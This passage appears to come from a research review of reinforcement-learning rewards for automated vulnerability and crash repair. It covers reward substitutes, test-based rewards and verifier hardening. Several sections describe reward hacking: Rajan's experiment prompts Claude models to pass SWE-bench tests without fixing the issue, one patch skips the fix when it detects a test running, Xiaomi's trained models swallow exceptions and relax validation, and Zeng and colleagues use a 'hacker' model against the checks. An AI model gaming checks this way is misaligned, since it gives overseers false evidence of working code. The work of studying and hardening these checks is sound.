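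In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on vulnerability repair this way. They used agents to convert more than 1,000 public vulnerability records into runnable tasks, each with one test for the vulnerability and another for normal function. They recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on the tasks and trained the much smaller Qwen3-32B on the recordings. The table gives its success rates on their own benchmark, LiveCVEBench, and on PatchEval.

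| Training data | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 4,000 attempts at general command-line tasks | 21.7% | 14.6% |
| 3,000 attempts at vulnerability tasks | 31.1% | 19.8% |
| 4,000 attempts at vulnerability tasks | 35.8% | 23.6% |

The general tasks alone produced about half of the improvement. Before training, the model took about 16 steps per task and submitted fixes without checking them. After training, it took about 58 steps and tested its fixes, so part of what it learned was probably careful working habits rather than security skills. The training data was mostly Python, JavaScript and Go, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory errors in C.

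The tasks themselves can be faulty. Luo and colleagues' system reported building 499 benchmark tasks successfully, but 187 of them failed a manual check. Some tasks replaced the vulnerable program with a mock-up, and others tested the fix by searching the source code for certain text, a test that a patch could pass without changing what the program does. The same system built the training tasks, so some of those probably have similar faults.

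### What repair models have learned from

Most reinforcement learning for vulnerability repair does not run the patches. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classifies vulnerability detection and repair as an area with limited or no execution. Ordinary program repair, by contrast, gets its reward mainly from tests.

*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes a substitute used by SecRepair, which rewards a patch by how closely its changes match the official fix. This takes little compute and works for any bug with a published fix, but it can score a wrong patch above a correct one. In the comma-separated-table code, the official fix might count the double quotes in a field. A patch that allocates `2 * strlen(s) + 3` bytes is also correct but looks quite different. A copy of the official fix that counted single quotes instead would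 match almost perfectly and leave the overflow in place.

SeCuRepair, the system in *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), tries to reduce this problem by rewarding patches that have the same meaning as the official fix but different wording, though it still computes the reward without running the patches.

Another substitute is a second model that judges the patch. Masud and colleagues list a learned verifier as the reward for Vul-R2, which writes explanations and patches for C and C++ code. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* instead describes Vul-R2's second training stage as learning from verifiable rewards, a term that usually means automatic checks. Because these accounts differ, it is safest not to count Vul-R2 as a model trained on execution results.

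Luo and colleagues used a learned judge to check their generated tasks, and it wrongly approved 16 of 70, mostly because it accepted the agents' excuses for taking shortcuts. After they gave it detailed criteria and told it to ignore those excuses, it agreed with human reviewers on 500 cases. A judge that supplies a training reward should probably not see the agent's defence of its patch.

Rewarding safety alone can also stop a program from working properly. SecCoderX, from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), trains a model to write secure code. Its main reward comes from a learned model that judges vulnerabilities, and a separate reward encourages keeping the original code's structure. Without the structure reward, the safety score rose slightly but the code worked much less well. A crash reward without functional tests would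 have the same weakness.

### A retriever trained on repair results

Few published systems train on whether a patch stops the crash. The clearest example comes from Team Atlanta, which Trail of Bits believed was the only AIxCC finalist with custom-trained models. Team Atlanta trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rather than the model that writes the patch. The small model learned to request the definitions that a larger model would need, such as the missing Nginx types described earlier.

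Kim and colleagues describe the training. The small model reads a summary of the crash and asks for functions and types over four rounds. GPT-4.1 then writes a patch from the collected code, and the system tests it. The reward has two parts, with fixed weights *a* and *b*:

    reward = a × (requests are well formed) + b × (final patch is sound)

A sound patch compiles, removes the vulnerability and preserves the program's function. For many bugs, one of the 12 attempts in a group earned the full reward long before the average reward rose, so the model had early successes to learn from. For other bugs, the reward stayed at zero for long stretches.

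This reward gives little information about each individual request. Even without the missing Nginx types, 5 of 20 patches compiled, so a good patch can follow a poor set of requests by luck. A weak test would affect the small model only indirectly. The model couldn't learn to write superficial guards, but it might learn to fetch only the code around the crash if that was enough for GPT-4.1 to write such a guard.

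The training set had only seven bugs. The model practised on one bug until its results stopped improving, then moved to the next, and Kim and colleagues found that it partly forgot what it had learned from earlier bugs. At three successive stages of training, Team Atlanta obtained sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of 18 bugs. The team concludes that the training improved the choice of code, but it doesn't report the untrained model's score on those bugs or say whether they include the seven training bugs. The results therefore show that this kind of training can be run, but they can't be used to determine how much it helps.

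Larger experiments are lacking partly because vulnerabilities take work to set up and patches take time to build. *RELAY* (2026), which describes a system for rebuilding old software, lists the requirements for a runnable vulnerability: the project must build, the right program must run, and the recorded input must still trigger the bug. During training, each patch also needs its own build. For the Wireshark version that took 492 seconds to build, a single group of 16 patches would take more than two hours, although reusing earlier build results would shorten this.

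### Rewarding reproduction instead of repair

Sanitizer output is already a common reward for finding bugs. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists it among the usual reward sources, alongside code coverage and fuzzing results. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a pair of general-purpose models, is a large recent example. Cybersecurity tasks made up 4% of the models' reinforcement learning and required them to write an input that triggered a known bug.

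A crash alone is not enough to earn the reward, because a complex C or C++ project can crash in dozens of ways. Xiaomi takes two facts from the original sanitizer report and compares them with the new one:

    reward = 1  if the error type is the same, and
                the topmost function from the project's own code is the same
             0  otherwise

For the table code, the new report would have to show a heap buffer overflow in `write_quoted`. The inputs `a"b` and `a"b"c` would both earn the reward, but an input that caused a null-pointer crash in another function would not.

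Xiaomi considered two alternatives to comparing two short pieces of text. The first accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable program but not the officially fixed version. This check can reject a good reproducer if the official fix is incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. The second used a language model as a judge, which gave different verdicts on the same input. Text comparison is fast and always gives the same answer for the same input, but it could accept a different bug of the same type in the same function.

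Matching works for reproduction because one crash is enough to show that a bug exists. A repair has to prevent the bug on every input, and one clean run can't show that. Rewarding a patch when the report no longer matches would be even weaker than an ordinary replay, because renaming `write_quoted` or making the program crash in a different function would earn the reward. Requiring no sanitizer error at all would make the reward an ordinary replay, with the same weaknesses.

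Rewarding reproduction also takes less computation than rewarding repair, since every attempt at a bug can use the same compiled program. The cybersecurity benchmarks that Xiaomi reports measure reproduction and exploitation, so they don't show whether training on reproduction improves repair. It might help indirectly, because a model that is good at triggering a bug could look for variants that break its own patches.

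### Tests that reward wrong patches

Rajan also tested how easily a model can earn a reward without solving the task, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of reported issues in Python projects. Rajan gave a Claude model the issue, the tests and the start of the official fix, and told it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on further inputs and compared their behaviour.

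On 11 tasks (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, produced an accepted patch that behaved differently from the official fix. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. Some of these differences may not matter. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

These figures measure how vulnerable the tests are to deliberate attack, so they don't predict how often an ordinary attempt will be wrong. But they show that the same tests become less reliable as the model improves, so a reward that works at the start of training could fail later.

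One of the patches inspected the call stack and skipped the real fix only when a test function was running. The equivalent in crash repair would be a patch that detects the fuzzing harness.

Each wrong patch could be blocked by adding a test, but models often write bad tests. Of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for this purpose, 61.9% failed on the official fix. Using such a test as a reward would penalize a correct patch. A model that judged whether the new tests blocked the wrong patches was also unreliable. Of its approvals, 61 could be checked by execution, and 30 of those were wrong.

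Running every new test on both the official fix and the wrong patch is more reliable. A test counts only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. In a later part of the audit, Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B.

The 61.9% figure should not carry over directly to crash repair. A new reproducer needs no expected output, so it avoids many of the mistakes a model can make in a Python test. It can still be invalid, for instance if it triggers an unrelated bug, but running it on the official fix would usually reveal that. Tests that check a program's output can have the wrong expected output in either setting.

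A correct patch may still fail a test that the official fix passes, for example because the patch allocates a different amount of memory.

### Hardening the checks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, guard against that problem by replaying several legitimate solutions. They also automate the search for weaknesses:

1. The system moves the checks to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
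2. A model called the hacker, which can read the checks, tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, another model, the fixer, changes the checks or the list of copied files.
4. The system accepts the change only if it passes a review, known legitimate solutions still succeed, and a model with no hints can still solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats.

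GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, and stronger models then attacked them. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt.

| | Original | After step 1 | After the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks by a model that can read the checks | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

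In a simpler version with only one round of repair, removing the safeguards in step 4 made the checks harder to attack but reduced legitimate success from 93.8% to 83.0%.

The 63.1% figure suggests a risk for training. Reinforcement learning makes many attempts against the same checks, so a model may discover their weaknesses even if it never reads the checks.

Moving the checks to a separate environment should transfer easily to crash repair, since it is the same idea as grading a patch on a clean copy of the source. The hacker and fixer are harder to adapt because they rely on a judge to decide whether the hacker cheated. Most wrong crash patches look like legitimate defensive code, so the judge would have to decide whether the patch is correct, and even human reviewers often disagree about that.

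### Ranking the patches that pass

Xiaomi also tries to improve the reward by comparing passing solutions with each other. In its general coding tasks, models trained only on test results increasingly swallowed exceptions, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These changes resemble incorrect crash patches, such as the Atlantis patch that caught a parser's exception and returned null. Xiaomi's observation is the most direct evidence that a test-based reward can encourage such patches, although it reports no figures for how common these changes became.

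For some tasks, a model writes scoring criteria in advance, and a grader uses them to score both the solution and how the agent worked. The reward is the test result (0 or 1) multiplied by both scores. Suppose the two scores multiply to 1 for the three correct patches in the earlier example and 0.5 for the three wrong patches that also pass the test. The advantages become +1.12 for correct patches, −0.16 for wrong ones that pass and −1.44 for failures, so training now mildly discourages the wrong patches that pass. The scores can also separate patches in a group where every attempt passes.

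For most coding tasks, Xiaomi instead has a grader compare the attempts during training and shift credit from worse passing solutions to better ones. Before the shift, each of the six passing patches has a credit of 0.25 (its reward minus the group mean). If the grader rates the wrong patches half as high as the correct ones, each correct patch gets about 0.33 and each wrong one about 0.17, so training still reinforces the wrong patches, but less. The grader sets a reward to zero only if it confirms that the agent cheated, for example by copying a published fix.

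Models trained with this grader tended to write smaller and more precise patches. But the method depends on the grader detecting flaws in a patch, and an incomplete guard that looks careful could get a high score.

*COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write programs over several attempts, first rewarded them for the share of tests passed. This partial credit taught the models to keep producing partly correct programs, so COBALT's developers switched to a reward with separate stages. A crash-repair reward that gave a little credit for compiling and more for a clean replay could similarly teach a model to stop the crash without fixing the underlying bug.

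### A stricter reward for crash repair

The bugs used in training are old and, unlike new bugs, have known official fixes. A reward can therefore use all of PatchBench's checks, with the official fix as the reference, and be 1 only for patches that pass every check. Fuzzing has to run only once per bug, before training starts. Most of the remaining work is building each patch once, which a replay reward also requires.

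Of the Codex patches in PatchBench that stopped the original crash, about 43% were wrong, compared with about 7% of those that passed all the checks. Basing the reward on these checks would reduce the share of rewards going to wrong patches by roughly the same amount, at least at the start of training. That share might rise again as the model learned to write wrong patches that pass, so the evaluation should use variants and bugs that were not used in the reward. Some official fixes are incomplete, and a reward based on one would penalize better patches.

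No published experiment appears to have tested such a reward or measured whether replay-based training makes a model's patches worse. Rajan cites one trial on short Python exercises, where training with leaky tests changed the results on new problems by only 0.20 points. This is some evidence that weak tests don't do lasting harm, but crash repair may differ because far more wrong patches pass a replay, and a guard at the crash site is easy to write for almost any bug. A direct test of the reward's effect would train two copies of one model on the same bugs, one with replay and existing tests and the other with the stricter reward, then compare their false discovery rates on new bugs.
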